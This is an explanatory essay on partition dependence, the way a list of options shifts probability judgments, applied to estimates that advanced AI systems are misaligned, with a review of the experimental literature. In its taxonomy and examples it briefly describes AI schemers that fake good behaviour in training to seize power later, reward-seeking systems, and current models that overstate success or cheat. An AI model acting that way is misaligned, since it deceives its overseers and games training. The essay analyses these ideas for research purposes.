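# Partition dependence in credences about AI misalignment

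## What partition dependence is, and how it enters estimates of AI misalignment

Partition dependence is a change in the probability someone gives an event when only the list of possibilities changes. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* documented how the probabilities people state lean toward equal shares across whatever events a question lists. Estimates of AI misalignment are exposed to this effect because people have to make them by judgment, without a record of past frequencies to supply them. To do so, they first have to divide up the ways an AI system's goals might turn out, and there is no agreed way to do this.

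Suppose a researcher asks an engineer how likely it is that a certain advanced AI system is misaligned, meaning roughly that it has goals its developers did not want. The question allows two answers, aligned and misaligned, and the engineer gives misaligned 35 percent. A week later the researcher asks about the same system, this time with a list of one aligned kind of system and nine misaligned kinds. The engineer gives the aligned kind 45 percent and the nine misaligned kinds a total of 55 percent. The engineer is fictional, but most of the kinds on the list come from published work.

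| Kind of system | What it is after |
|---|---|
| Aligned | What its developers intended |
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | A high score on the current training episode |
| Return-on-the-action seeker | Strong reinforcement of each single action |
| Deployment influence seeker | Selection for use in deployment, even at the cost of reward |
| Goal-guarding schemer | Power later; it behaves well so that training will leave its goals alone |
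| Other schemer | Power later; it behaves well in training for some other strategic reason |
| Pursuer of a bad target | Exactly what training rewarded, where the developers chose the reward badly |
| Pursuer of a stray proxy | Something that went along with reward in training, such as collecting keys when the task was to open chests |
| Kludge | A patchwork of narrow aims that together scored well in training |
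| Catch-all | Any other unwanted goal |

The three seekers and the kludge follow *Fitness-Seekers*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The schemers, the bad target and the stray proxy are adapted from a taxonomy that Carlsmith (2023) drew up in *Scheming AIs* to examine whether advanced models might fake good behaviour. In this literature, an episode is roughly the period over which training pushes a model to do well.

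### The basic terms

Philosophers call the strength of a belief a degree of belief, or credence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains. A credence is a number between 0 and 1. The engineer's first credence in "misaligned", for example, was 0.35. A partition is a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true, and each possibility is called a cell. Refining a partition means replacing one cell with several narrower cells that together cover the same possibilities. The table refines the yes/no question by splitting "misaligned" into narrower cells and leaving "aligned" whole.

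Few lists of AI outcomes are partitions as they stand. Carlsmith points out that one model can mix several of these motivations, and Redwood Research expects blurry boundaries between its kinds. The engineer therefore needs a tie-break, such as sorting each system by its strongest unwanted goal, and a catch-all cell for whatever nobody has thought of. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, for instance, sketches five possible futures that "aren't exhaustive or mutually exclusive", among them "Slopolis", where capable AIs turn out poor work that looks good, and "Lurkville", where AIs plot and nobody catches them. Without a tie-break and a catch-all, credences in the five could add up to 0.7 or 1.4 without any error, and the sum over the bad ones need not equal the probability of a bad future.

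From here on, a system counts as misaligned if it has a goal that its developers did not intend and would not want, and if that goal is strong enough that the system would act against their instructions to serve it, given the chance. Otherwise it is aligned. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later for its own goals. Every schemer is therefore misaligned, but most kinds of misaligned system in the table are not schemers.

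### Why splitting an event leaves its probability alone

A person's credences are coherent when they obey the rules of probability. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, give the standard list: every credence lies between 0 and 1, a contradiction gets 0, a tautology gets 1, and where two propositions exclude each other, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the credences in each. That last rule is additivity. Let M stand for "the system is misaligned", and let M1 to Mk be the cells into which someone splits it. Then

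P(M) = P(M1) + P(M2) + ... + P(Mk).

The proof applies the two-proposition rule repeatedly. M is true exactly when M1 or one of the remaining cells is true. These alternatives exclude each other, so P(M) equals P(M1) plus the credence that one of M2 to Mk is true. The same step then separates M2 from the rest, and so on until a single cell remains.

Support is the strength of a judge's evidence for an event, before any influence from the list. If a judge's support for "misaligned" is 0.2, that 0.2 might be split four ways as follows.

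| Cell | Support |
|---|---|
| M1: seekers of reward, reinforcement or influence | 0.08 |
| M2: pursuers of a bad target or stray proxy, and kludges | 0.06 |
| M3: schemers | 0.04 |
| M4: any other unwanted goal | 0.02 |
| M: misaligned, in total | 0.20 |
| Aligned | 0.80 |

These numbers are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic, and are not forecasts. Carlsmith estimates the probability of scheming alone at about 25 percent for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation, and was trained with standard methods. By additivity, anyone who accepts that figure must assign at least 25 percent to "misaligned" under the same conditions, which is more than M's total probability in the table. Carlsmith describes the estimate as "pulling a number from my gut", and estimates made this way are the kind that a list of possibilities can influence.

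Splitting M gives the judge new propositions to hold opinions about, but it does not change the circumstances in which M is true. The 0.2 on the left of the equation therefore stays the same however finely the right side is divided. The judge may decide to raise the probability of a schemer from 0.04 to 0.10. If the other three cells keep their values, M rises to 0.26 and "aligned" falls to 0.74. But that is a change of mind about whether the system is aligned, and it needs a reason beyond seeing "schemer" listed as a separate possibility.

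However, additivity applies to the credences a person holds at one time, and the engineer gave the two answers a week apart. Each answer is coherent on its own, since 0.35 and 0.65 sum to 1, as do 0.55 and 0.45. Whether the change between them was a mistake depends on what caused it.

### Bias, rule and learning

One cause is a bias in judgment. The researchers who documented partition dependence surmise that people start from an ignorance prior, which gives each of n listed cells a probability of 1/n, and then adjust too little for what they know. For "misaligned", the ignorance prior is 1/2 on the yes/no question and 9/10 on the ten-cell list. A judge with support of 0.2 who moves only part of the way from the prior to 0.2 will overshoot on both questions, and by more on the ten-cell list. The engineer's answers fit this account exactly if the engineer's support was also 0.2: 0.35 is halfway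 between 0.2 and 0.5, and 0.55 is halfway between 0.2 and 0.9. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models judged probability this way, as a weighted mixture of support and equal shares, and calls partition dependence a judgmental bias. The engineer's answers also show subadditivity, in which the judged probabilities of the parts add up to more than the judged probability of the whole.

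The word "bias" is apt because the engineer did not intend this effect. The engineer has evidence that some kinds are more likely than others, but the list weakens that evidence's influence on the estimates. If the engineer saw the two totals side by side, they would presumably want to withdraw at least one.

Someone can also assign equal credences on purpose by following the principle of indifference, which gives equal credence to possibilities when no evidence favours any of them. *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, by Pettigrew, describes a person who follows this principle and has no information about the politics of a friend, Jan. The person gives 1/3 each to liberal, centrist and conservative, then learns that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. There are now four positions and still no information about how common each one is, so the person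 moves to 1/4 each. This raises the credence that Jan is a liberal of either kind from 1/3 to 1/2.

The philosopher Pettigrew thinks one might reasonably do this, since the person would have chosen these credences at the outset if they had considered all four positions. One could object that ordoliberals are only a subtype of liberals and should share the liberals' third. Pettigrew replies that political movements compete to have their position accepted as a main category, so whether a position is classed as a main category or a subtype doesn't indicate how many people hold it. Even if one rejects this reply, the person breaks no rule of probability at either stage, because 1/4 and 1/4 add up to the new 1/2.

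In the running example, the same rule gives "misaligned" 1/2 when the list has two cells and 4/5 when it has five, regardless of the support of 0.2. Some counting arguments, which infer what an AI's goal probably is from how many possible goals there are of each kind, rely on this sort of reasoning. The people who make these arguments chose the rule rather than applying it by mistake, so the dispute is about whether it is a good rule. In one respect, their position is harder to defend than that of Jan's friend in Pettigrew's example, who had not known of the fourth position. An analyst who has known all nine misaligned kinds for years can get 1/2 or 9/10 from the same knowledge, depending on whether the list puts those kinds in one cell or gives each its own.

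The remaining cause is learning, which may justify a changed total. A list can mention something the reader had never considered. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate the ways this can happen with a person guessing which film a cinema will show. The person at first considers French or German films, and thrillers or comedies. They refine these possibilities when they realise that the language might be easy or difficult, and expand them when they realise that the film might be a drama, a genre missing from their original list.

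Whether adding a category expands the old list or only refines it depends on what that list covered. Discussions of misaligned AI have often treated reward seekers and schemers as the central cases, and Redwood Research added kinds that fit neither description, such as a system that wants to be selected for deployment regardless of reward. This is an expansion for someone who had listed only reward seekers and schemers, but a refinement for someone who answered the yes/no question of whether an AI is misaligned. "Misaligned" already covered every unwanted goal, named or not.

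Refining a partition can still be informative. In another of Steele and Stefánsson's cases, the filmgoer associates easy language with thrillers and knows that the cinema's owner is simple-minded. Once it occurs to the filmgoer that films differ in difficulty, an easy film seems likelier, and therefore so does a thriller. The filmgoer has been told nothing new about tonight's film, but the new distinction connects two existing beliefs.

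An engineer could have a similar experience with the list of misaligned kinds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the engineer starts with a credence of 0.4 in "misaligned" and then sees the system pass what Redwood Research calls an honest test, in which developers truthfully offer a model control of its own training process and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The engineer assumes that an aligned system always passes and a misaligned one passes three times in eight, so the credence should fall to 0.4 × 0.375 / (0.4 × 0.375 + 0.6) = 0.2. The engineer then sees deployment influence seekers on the list, which are harder to spot than reward seekers because they will give up reward in order to be selected, and decides that a misaligned system would pass six times in ten. The same calculation now gives 0.24 / 0.84, or about 0.29, because passing the test is weaker evidence of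 alignment than the engineer had supposed.

Learning of an overlooked explanation can also lower the estimated probability of misalignment. Steele and Stefánsson describe someone who sees their partner enter a friend's house, suspects an affair, and becomes less sure when another friend suggests that the two might be planning a surprise party. Similarly, an engineer who has caught a model presenting shoddy work as finished may suspect an unwanted goal. Redwood Research notes that AIs may not be aware that their work is poor, and if the engineer had overlooked that explanation, they have some reason to lower their estimate.

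Philosophers disagree about what rule, if any, determines the size of such changes. One proposal, Reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between old credences constant when a person becomes aware of new possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson reject it as a general requirement because of cases like the cinema, and Pettigrew rejects it because of cases like Jan's. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues that we must settle how a person's set of possibilities changes before asking how credences should extend to the new ones. de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that the orthodox Bayesian framework is well suited to handling awareness growth, though many of the others think it needs amending.

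A practical check available now is to split the goal-guarding schemer cell into 31 cells, according to the day of the month on which the system finished training. This adds no information about alignment, so someone responding to the content of the list will leave their total probability of misalignment unchanged. But the ignorance prior, which gives each cell an equal share, rises from 0.9 to 0.975 for "misaligned" (39 of 40 cells), and a judge who leans toward that prior will be pulled toward the higher number.

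### Moving the line between aligned and misaligned

All of this assumes that M stays the same event throughout. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) shows how easily that assumption can fail. Thorstad finds that several published definitions of misalignment share the idea of goals or behaviour that people did not intend or would not want. By that standard, a system that cared even slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. Thorstad argues that misalignment in so weak a sense would be unsurprising and would do little to support predictions of catastrophe. An argument for catastrophe needs something stronger, and Thorstad offers two candidates. Under "catastrophic underweighting", a system assigns far too little disvalue to some forms of human disempowerment. Under "rapid swamping", it values some goal so much that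 feasible progress on it could outweigh the disvalue of disempowerment.

A judge could coherently give credence 0.9 to "has some undesirable goal, however slight", 0.2 to "misaligned" in the sense defined above, and 0.03 to rapid swamping. Each event contains the next, so additivity requires only that the credence not rise as the definition narrows. The green tea system counts as aligned under the definition of misalignment above, since a slight excess of enthusiasm for tea would not lead it to defy its developers.

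The same shift in what counts as misalignment can contribute to real disagreements. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a spectrum that runs from ordinary errors, such as advising someone to walk to a car wash, through exploiting loopholes or concealing information, to lasting objectives incompatible with human control. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by ASIS International, broadens the definition in a different way, counting goals that conflict with the intentions of users or society as well as those of developers. Redwood Research calls current models misaligned "in a mundane behavioral sense", citing exaggerated claims of success and some outright cheating, while many AI company employees call the same models well aligned. They disagree partly about what the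 models do and partly about what counts as misalignment.

A long list of categories can change what people count as misalignment without anyone noticing. On hearing the bare question, the engineer may have pictured something like a schemer. The table then included stray proxies and patchworks of narrow aims, so the engineer understood the question more broadly and was right to give a higher total. To find out whether the list itself changed the estimate, a researcher has to state the threshold for misalignment before asking either question. However, the decision-analysis researchers tested ambiguity about what each category covers as a rival explanation, and found that it could not fully account for partition dependence.

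## Experiments on how lists change judged probabilities

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) reports some of the earliest experiments on lists and probability judgments, which concerned cars that would not start. A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to analyse how complex systems fail. It sorts possible causes of failure into main branches and lists more specific causes under each one. If the person who draws the tree forgets a branch, the people who rely on it may underestimate how often that kind of failure will happen.

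The tree for the car had seven main branches: insufficient battery charge, a defective starting system, a defective ignition system, a defective fuel system, other engine problems, mischief or vandalism, and all other problems. The last is a catch-all cell, so the seven branches form a partition. Participants imagined 100 cases of a car that won't start and estimated how many belonged under each branch. Some saw the full tree, while others saw a tree from which the researchers had removed three branches. A car with a flat battery still fails to start when the tree has no battery branch, so it becomes one of the "other problems". The catch-all should therefore grow by whatever the missing branches would have received. The college students in the study gave these average answers, in cases out of 100:

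| Branch | Full tree | Tree without starting, ignition and mischief | Tree without battery, fuel and engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| What "all other problems" should have received | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

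Participants who saw the full tree attributed 39 cases to starting, ignition and mischief. When those branches were missing, the catch-all grew by only about 6 cases, and the three visible branches took up nearly all the rest. On the other short tree, the catch-all gained about 15 of the 53 missing cases. Psychologists call this pruning bias. Fischhoff and colleagues also split one branch into two, and participants judged the two together more important than the single branch. Adding detail to the tree made little difference.

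A lean toward equal shares can't be the only cause of the students' answers. Each short tree has four branches, so the ignorance prior is 25 cases per branch. A student who compromised between 25 and 46.8 would have given the catch-all a number between them, but the average was only 14.0. In the other short tree, the average was 22.7, which is also below both 25 and the corresponding 61.1. The students must also have underestimated how much the catch-all covered.

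Experienced mechanics did better than the students, but their error was still large. When shown a short tree, they raised the probability of the catch-all by only about half as much as they should have.

### Why people neglect what the list leaves out

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people assign too little probability to the catch-all: availability, ambiguity and credibility. Availability is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A student who sees no ignition branch may not think of ignition. Ambiguity would make the bias partly an illusion, because it is unclear which problems belong to which branch. A student with no ignition branch might reasonably count a worn spark plug under "other engine problems" instead of the catch-all. Credibility is the student's trust in whoever drew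 the tree. A student who assumes that an expert would have listed all the main causes will conclude that the unlisted ones are rare.

To test credibility, Russo and Kolzow varied how believable the cover story was. If participants assign the catch-all a low probability because they trust the tree, those with less reason to trust it should assign the catch-all a higher one. They also observed people generating causes for the fault, which let them separate the role of availability from that of the other two.

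All three explanations could apply to a list of AI outcomes. Suppose a list names only reward seekers, schemers and "other". A reader may never think of kludges, the patchwork systems from the earlier table. Or the reader may count kludges as a sort of reward seeker, or assume that the list's author would have named them if they were likely. Only failing to think of kludges is clearly a lapse in judgment, since reading a vague category broadly is a matter of interpretation and deferring to a competent author can be sensible.

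However, these explanations mainly concern items missing from a list. They are less useful when two people judge the same event, nothing is left out, and only the wording of the question differs.

### One event, two wordings

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked participants about the same event in two ways. Some judged the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week. Others judged the probability that the hottest day next week would be Sunday. The first wording suggests two cells, in which Sunday either is or isn't the hottest day, and so an ignorance prior of 1/2. The second suggests seven cells, one for each day, and so an ignorance prior of 1/7.

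*Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) gives the original results before repeating most of the studies. In the first study, 94 people answered questions about Sunday's temperature, the winner of a women's lacrosse title and which of the 30 Dow Jones Industrial Average stocks would rise most. Of the answers to the yes/no wordings, 19 percent were 1/2 and 19 percent were 1/n, where n is the number of days, teams or stocks. Of the answers to the which-one wordings, 8 percent were 1/2 and 49 percent were 1/n.

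To test whether the which-one wording makes any event sound less likely, regardless of how many cells it suggests, Fox and Rottenstreich asked 42 people for the probability that the warmest day of the week would fall on a weekday. Five of the seven days are weekdays, so the which-one wording raises the ignorance prior from 1/2 to 5/7, or about 0.71. The mean answer rose from 0.61 to 0.72, and the share of people answering 5/7 rose from 23 to 55 percent. This result is hard to explain if which-one wordings merely lower estimates.

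Participants in these studies had little relevant information, so one might expect them to rely on counting the possibilities. In two further studies, participants had relevant knowledge. In one, students estimated where their own score would fall within a group whose members they knew something about. In the other, 73 people read an extract from a letter of recommendation for a job applicant called K.T. and then judged K.T.'s chances. The median answer was 0.40 with the yes/no wording and 0.23 with the which-one wording.

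Finally, 144 people chose between a sure payment and a larger payment that depended on one company's stock rising more than any other in the index. No one had to state a probability. With the yes/no wording, 23 percent took the bet, compared with 11 percent with the which-one wording. The difference was barely statistically significant on a one-sided test.

### The 2025 replication

The original samples were small groups of students at US universities. Ding and Feldman repeated four of the five studies with 603 US adults from an online panel. Their study was a registered report, meaning that reviewers assessed the plan before data collection. They randomly assigned 300 people to the yes/no wordings and 303 to the which-one wordings, and everyone answered all the questions in random order. They replaced the University of Illinois, which no longer played in the lacrosse league, with the University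 of Michigan, and General Motors, which had left the index, with IBM. Unlike Fox and Rottenstreich, they told participants how many teams the league had, which was by then seven.

The table gives the results for the questions that asked for a probability. The effect size is the difference between the two groups' means divided by the standard deviation of the answers. It is positive when the difference goes in the predicted direction. Fox and Rottenstreich did not report separate statistics for the three questions in their opening study, so those rows share one original effect size.

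| Event | Ignorance prior: yes/no, which-one | Mean answer in 2025: yes/no, which-one | Effect size, 2003 | Effect size, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50%, 14% | 31.9%, 26.7% | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Michigan wins the lacrosse title | 50%, 14% | 27.7%, 25.1% | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| IBM rises most in the index | 50%, 3% | 19.8%, 18.0% | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| Warmest day is a weekday | 50%, 71% | 56.8%, 66.9% | 0.87 | 0.48 |
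| K.T. gets a job offer | 50%, 10% | 59.9%, 47.5% | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The weekday and job questions gave the clearest results, and both of Ding and Feldman's main statistical tests also detected a difference on the Sunday question. The evidence from the lacrosse question is weaker because the test that compares the ranking of answers detected a difference but the test that compares means did not. Neither test detected a difference on the IBM question. Only the job question had an effect on probability estimates that was consistent in size with the original.

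The result for the bet did not replicate. In 2025, 21 percent took the bet with the yes/no wording and 24 percent with the which-one wording, a statistically insignificant difference in the opposite direction from the original. However, the 2025 participants received a fixed fee whatever they chose, while in the original, randomly selected participants received what they had chosen.

Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful because three of the four studies met the criterion they had set in advance. They acknowledge that the criterion did not cover studies with three questions, and that they decided after seeing the data to count two out of three as a success. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the same results as "mixed". The evidence supports an effect on stated probabilities, usually smaller than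 the original studies suggested, but not an effect on bets.

The IBM question may have failed because the two wordings did not produce different partitions. About 41 percent of participants in each group gave an answer between 0 and 8 percent, the range that Ding and Feldman counted as matching 1/30. If that many people already had the 30 stocks in mind when they read the yes/no wording, the which-one wording could change little. Ding and Feldman suggest instead that financial questions may work differently from everyday ones. They also checked whether the order of the questions mattered. Among people who answered the IBM question first, the mean was 21.9 percent with the yes/no wording and 13.9 percent with the which-one wording, and one of the two tests detected a difference. Neither test detected a difference among everyone else. They concluded that any effect of order was probably very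 small.

For Sunday's temperature, the two ignorance priors are about 36 percentage points apart and the mean answers about 5 points apart, so the wording moved the average by 15 percent of the gap between the priors. The same calculation gives 8 percent for the lacrosse title, 4 percent for IBM, 31 percent for K.T.'s job and 47 percent for the weekday question. If judgments are a mixture of support and equal shares, these figures estimate the weight on equal shares, and they vary more than tenfold within one group of people on one occasion.

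The averages also hide differences between individuals. On the Sunday question, 48 percent of readers of the which-one wording answered within five points of 1/7, compared with 34 percent of readers of the yes/no wording. Some of the shift in the average may therefore come from people who adopted the ignorance prior, while others ignored it. An average weight of 15 percent on equal shares does not imply that each person used that weight.

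Ding and Feldman also asked everyone for the probability that each event would not happen. The average answers for "happen" and "not happen" summed to roughly 100 percent on nearly every question. If people had simply been careless, the two answers would often have failed to add up. The exception was the IBM question in its which-one wording, where the averages summed to about 93.5 percent. As with the engineer's two answers about misalignment, checking that an expert's probabilities sum to 1 will not reveal that a different list would have produced different probabilities that also sum to 1.

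### Counting cells, and choosing among them

In *Partition-Edit-Count*, Fox and Levav (2004) describe how people judge the probability of an event. People divide the possibilities into cells that they treat as interchangeable, eliminate any cells that new information rules out, count those that remain, and report the fraction in which the event occurs.

The Monty Hall problem shows how striking out eliminated options and splitting the probability equally among the rest can go wrong. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, always opens another door with no prize behind it, then offers the contestant a switch to the last door. Most people strike out the opened door and give the other two a probability of 1/2 each. But the host could always open a losing door, so seeing one does not change the 1/3 probability that the first pick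 was right, and the last door has the other 2/3. The two remaining doors are not interchangeable, because the host's knowledge affected which of them stayed closed.

Fox and Levav found that irrelevant information, small changes in wording and the grouping of events all influenced answers to such problems, as their account predicts. A fourth study extended the account to cases where people have evidence that some cells are more likely than others. This extension matters for lists of AI goals because few people who estimate the probability of misalignment believe that every goal on the list is equally likely.

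*Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) describes partition dependence in how people divide resources and make consumer choices, as well as in how they judge probabilities. In one well-known experiment, people picked candies from three bowls holding four types between them, and tended to spread their picks across the bowls as well as across the types. Ding and Feldman describe conflicting attempts to replicate this work. Reichelson and colleagues (2017) found no evidence that the arrangement of the candy affected the choices of children or adults, whereas Li and Feldman (2025) replicated the earlier findings on choice and allocation. The evidence that partitions affect choices is therefore less settled than the evidence that they affect stated probabilities.

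### The lists that analysts draw up

In all the wording experiments, participants had to infer the partition from how a question was phrased. Professional analysts usually write the partition down and ask an expert for the probability of each cell. Fox and Clemen tested this method in the five studies of *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*.

Study 1 found partition dependence for discrete events, which are separate outcomes such as the possible winners of a contest. Study 2 found it for continuous variables, which can take any value in a range. Continuous variables give the analyst more freedom because they have no natural boundaries between cells. For example, an analyst might want the probability that oil will cost more than $80 a barrel at the end of the year. If the ranges are "under $60", "$60 to $80" and "over $80", the ignorance prior for a price above $80 is 1/3.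 If they are "under $80", "$80 to $100" and "over $100", it is 2/3. Both lists are complete and neither is misleading, but an expert who leans toward equal shares will report a higher probability of oil above $80 when given the second.

In Studies 3 and 4, the bias became smaller as knowledge of the question's subject increased. The participants in Study 5 also showed the bias, though they were top experts in decision analysis, the field whose practitioners design these lists and advise others on how to use them.

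Fox and Clemen argue that the usual explanations of pruning bias in fault trees, which are ambiguity, availability and demand effects, can't fully account for partition dependence. Demand effects are changes in participants' behaviour caused by their beliefs about what the researcher wants or expects. For example, a participant might suppose that an analyst who lists five events considers all five worth taking seriously. This is close to the credibility explanation that Russo and Kolzow tested.

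The oil example shows why availability and ambiguity do not easily explain partition dependence with numerical ranges. Everyone knows that the price could be $70 or $110, so listing ranges that contain those prices reminds nobody of a forgotten possibility. A range such as "$80 to $100" also has exact boundaries, which leave little room to misread it. Demand effects are harder to exclude, since any list might seem to hint at what its author believes. But professionals in decision analysis know that an analyst can draw the boundaries in many ways, so they have less reason than most people to treat them as a hint.

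The claim is only that these explanations are incomplete. In the fault-tree results, the catch-all received less than an equal share, so a pull toward equal shares can't be the only cause, and availability is a natural candidate for another. Likewise, a long list of unwanted AI goals may bring new possibilities to mind, widen the meaning of "misaligned", and pull answers toward equal shares. The total probability doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

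### Observed frequencies and ranges of probability

People might lean toward equal shares only because they lack data. *Between Ignorance and Truth*, by See, Fox and Rottenstreich (2006), tests whether the effect remains when people have data. In three studies, participants watched sequences of objects, such as coloured shapes, that varied in several attributes, and then judged how likely particular attributes were. The researchers controlled how often each attribute value appeared, so the judgments could be compared with a correct answer.

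Suppose the objects come in two shapes and four colours, and that 40 percent of them are triangles and 40 percent are red. Someone who relied only on what they had seen would give triangles and red objects the same probability. But the ignorance prior, which treats each possible value of an attribute as equally likely, is 1/2 for a triangle and 1/4 for red. Someone who mixes the two will therefore judge triangles to be more common than red objects. The participants in the studies compromised in this way between an attribute's observed frequency and its ignorance prior.

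Participants who were more confident in what they had learned leaned less toward equal shares. When the researchers made the ignorance prior especially noticeable, however, the bias was strong regardless of confidence. For this effect, the prior had to be noticeable when participants gave their probabilities, but not while they watched the objects. A person can thus learn frequencies without any particular list in mind and still be influenced by the list that comes with the question.

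Another possible remedy is to let people express ignorance directly. Someone who knows nothing about seven possible events, but must give a single probability for each, has to say something like 1/7. With lower and upper probabilities, also called imprecise probabilities, the same person can say that an event has a probability of at least 0.05 and at most 0.9. A range this wide could stay the same however someone divides up the alternatives. Smithson and colleagues, in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, tested whether people without special training use ranges in this way. In two studies, participants still anchored on 1/n, and their lower and upper probabilities depended on the partition.

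In surveys that ask several questions in a row, one answer can also influence the next. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, examined continuous variables with several anchors, which are starting values that people adjust from too little. An equal share is one such anchor, and an earlier answer can be another. They found that anchoring persisted even with careful questionnaire design, and recommend estimating the bias with a model and correcting for it afterwards.

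### Expertise, feedback and questions about AI goals

Knowledge of the subject reduced partition dependence in Fox and Clemen's third and fourth studies. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a parallel result on pruning bias. In its first experiment, people with more domain knowledge were more accurate and less biased, but even they did not fully adjust for the causes missing from a fault tree. Knowledge of probability gives weaker protection, as the decision analysts showed. In related work on hiring, cited by Ding and Feldman, Feng and colleagues (2020) grouped job applicants by criteria such as gender, nationality or university. People selected a more diverse set of applicants on whichever criterion defined the groups, and so did experienced human resources professionals.

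The wording of a question can still sway people who have relevant information, if that information doesn't settle the answer. In the 2025 replication, participants who judged K.T.'s chances had a letter describing the applicant and knew that the company would make offers to 10 of its 100 applicants. The wording still moved their answers by 12 percentage points on average, more than for any other event. The letter was difficult to convert into a number, and the median answers of 70 and 50 percent were far above the 10 percent of applicants who would get an offer.

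Estimates of AI misalignment resemble K.T.'s case more than the mechanics'. A mechanic who suspects the battery can replace it and see whether the car starts, and over the years builds up a rough count of causes. AI researchers have a lot of domain knowledge about how developers train models and how current models behave. But the estimates concern the goals of more advanced systems, and no researcher has a count of how many such systems turned out to be schemers, reward seekers or aligned. A researcher who estimated a 10 percent chance of scheming last year has usually seen no result that could show whether that estimate was too high.

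The size of the effect among AI researchers is uncertain, because participants in these experiments judged weather, cars, stocks and job applicants. In the replication, shifts ranged from 4 to 47 percent of the gap between the ignorance priors. The effect also appeared among mechanics and decision analysts, which suggests that expertise in AI would not eliminate it.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether partition dependence affects a particular expert. In the studies with coloured shapes, more confident participants were less inclined to divide probability equally among the listed options, but their confidence concerned frequencies they had observed. An AI researcher can be just as confident because of a theory. That confidence might make their estimates vary less from list to list, but stable estimates can still be wrong. Someone who gives misalignment a probability of 2 percent on every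 list shows no partition dependence, and neither does someone who gives it 95 percent.

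## How a finer list raises or lowers the total

In the experiments, judged probabilities fell between what people's evidence supported and an equal share for each item on the list. Two formulas based on this finding predict how far a given list should move the total for "misaligned". Their predictions are close for short lists but differ widely for long ones. Neither formula covers every effect of extra detail, since some ways of adding it make an event seem less likely.

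### A weighted average of evidence and equal shares

The simpler formula is the mixture proposed in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*. On a list of n cells,

judged probability of a cell = λ/n + (1 − λ) × support.

λ (lambda) is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a judge gives to the ignorance prior. A judge with λ = 0 reports the support and ignores the list, while a judge with λ = 1 gives every cell 1/n whatever the evidence. The judged probabilities sum to 1 because the n equal shares add up to λ and the weighted supports add up to 1 − λ.

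Suppose that k of the n cells are kinds of misaligned system and that their supports add up to S. Adding the formula over those k cells gives

judged total for "misaligned" = λ × k/n + (1 − λ) × S.

The list affects the total only through k/n, the fraction of its cells that are misaligned. How S divides among those cells makes no difference.

The engineer's two answers implied a λ of 0.5, but the examples from here on use λ = 0.4 and keep the support for "misaligned" at 0.2. With one misaligned cell and one aligned cell, the total is 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32. Four misaligned cells against one aligned cell give 0.44, and nine against one give 0.48. One misaligned cell against nine aligned cells gives 0.16, which is less than the support of 0.2.

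The total minus S is λ × (k/n − S), so a list inflates the total when the fraction of misaligned cells is larger than the support and deflates it when the fraction is smaller. A list with one misaligned cell and four aligned ones would give exactly 0.2, but an analyst would already need to know the support to choose it.

Changing the list can never move the total by more than λ. With one aligned cell, adding misaligned cells moves k/n toward 1 and the total toward λ + (1 − λ)S, which is 0.52 here. With one misaligned cell, adding aligned cells moves k/n toward 0 and the total toward (1 − λ)S, or 0.12. These limits differ by λ whatever the support. Most of the movement comes from the first few added cells. With one aligned cell, going from one misaligned cell to two adds 0.067 to the total, but going from nine to ten adds only 0.004.

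A λ of 0.4 is high. All but one of the questions in the 2025 replication implied a smaller weight, and the question about Sunday's temperature implied 0.15. With a λ of 0.15, a judge with support of 0.2 would say about 0.25 on the yes/no question and 0.31 on the ten-cell list. That difference is enough to matter to someone comparing two surveys, but it is much smaller than the engineer's jump from 0.35 to 0.55.

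### The same compromise in odds

Fox and Rottenstreich, who ran the original wording experiments, proposed a formula that works with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Applied to a list with k misaligned cells out of n, the formula is

odds of "misaligned" = (k/(n − k))^λ × (S/(1 − S))^(1 − λ).

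The first ratio compares the number of misaligned cells with the number of aligned ones, and the second compares the evidence for the two sides. Fox and Levav, who restate the formula in order to extend it to conditional probabilities, use λ for the weight on the evidence. The version above swaps the two exponents so that λ remains the weight on equal shares. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted average, which is why people describe this as a log-odds model:

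log odds = λ × log(k/(n − k)) + (1 − λ) × log(S/(1 − S)).

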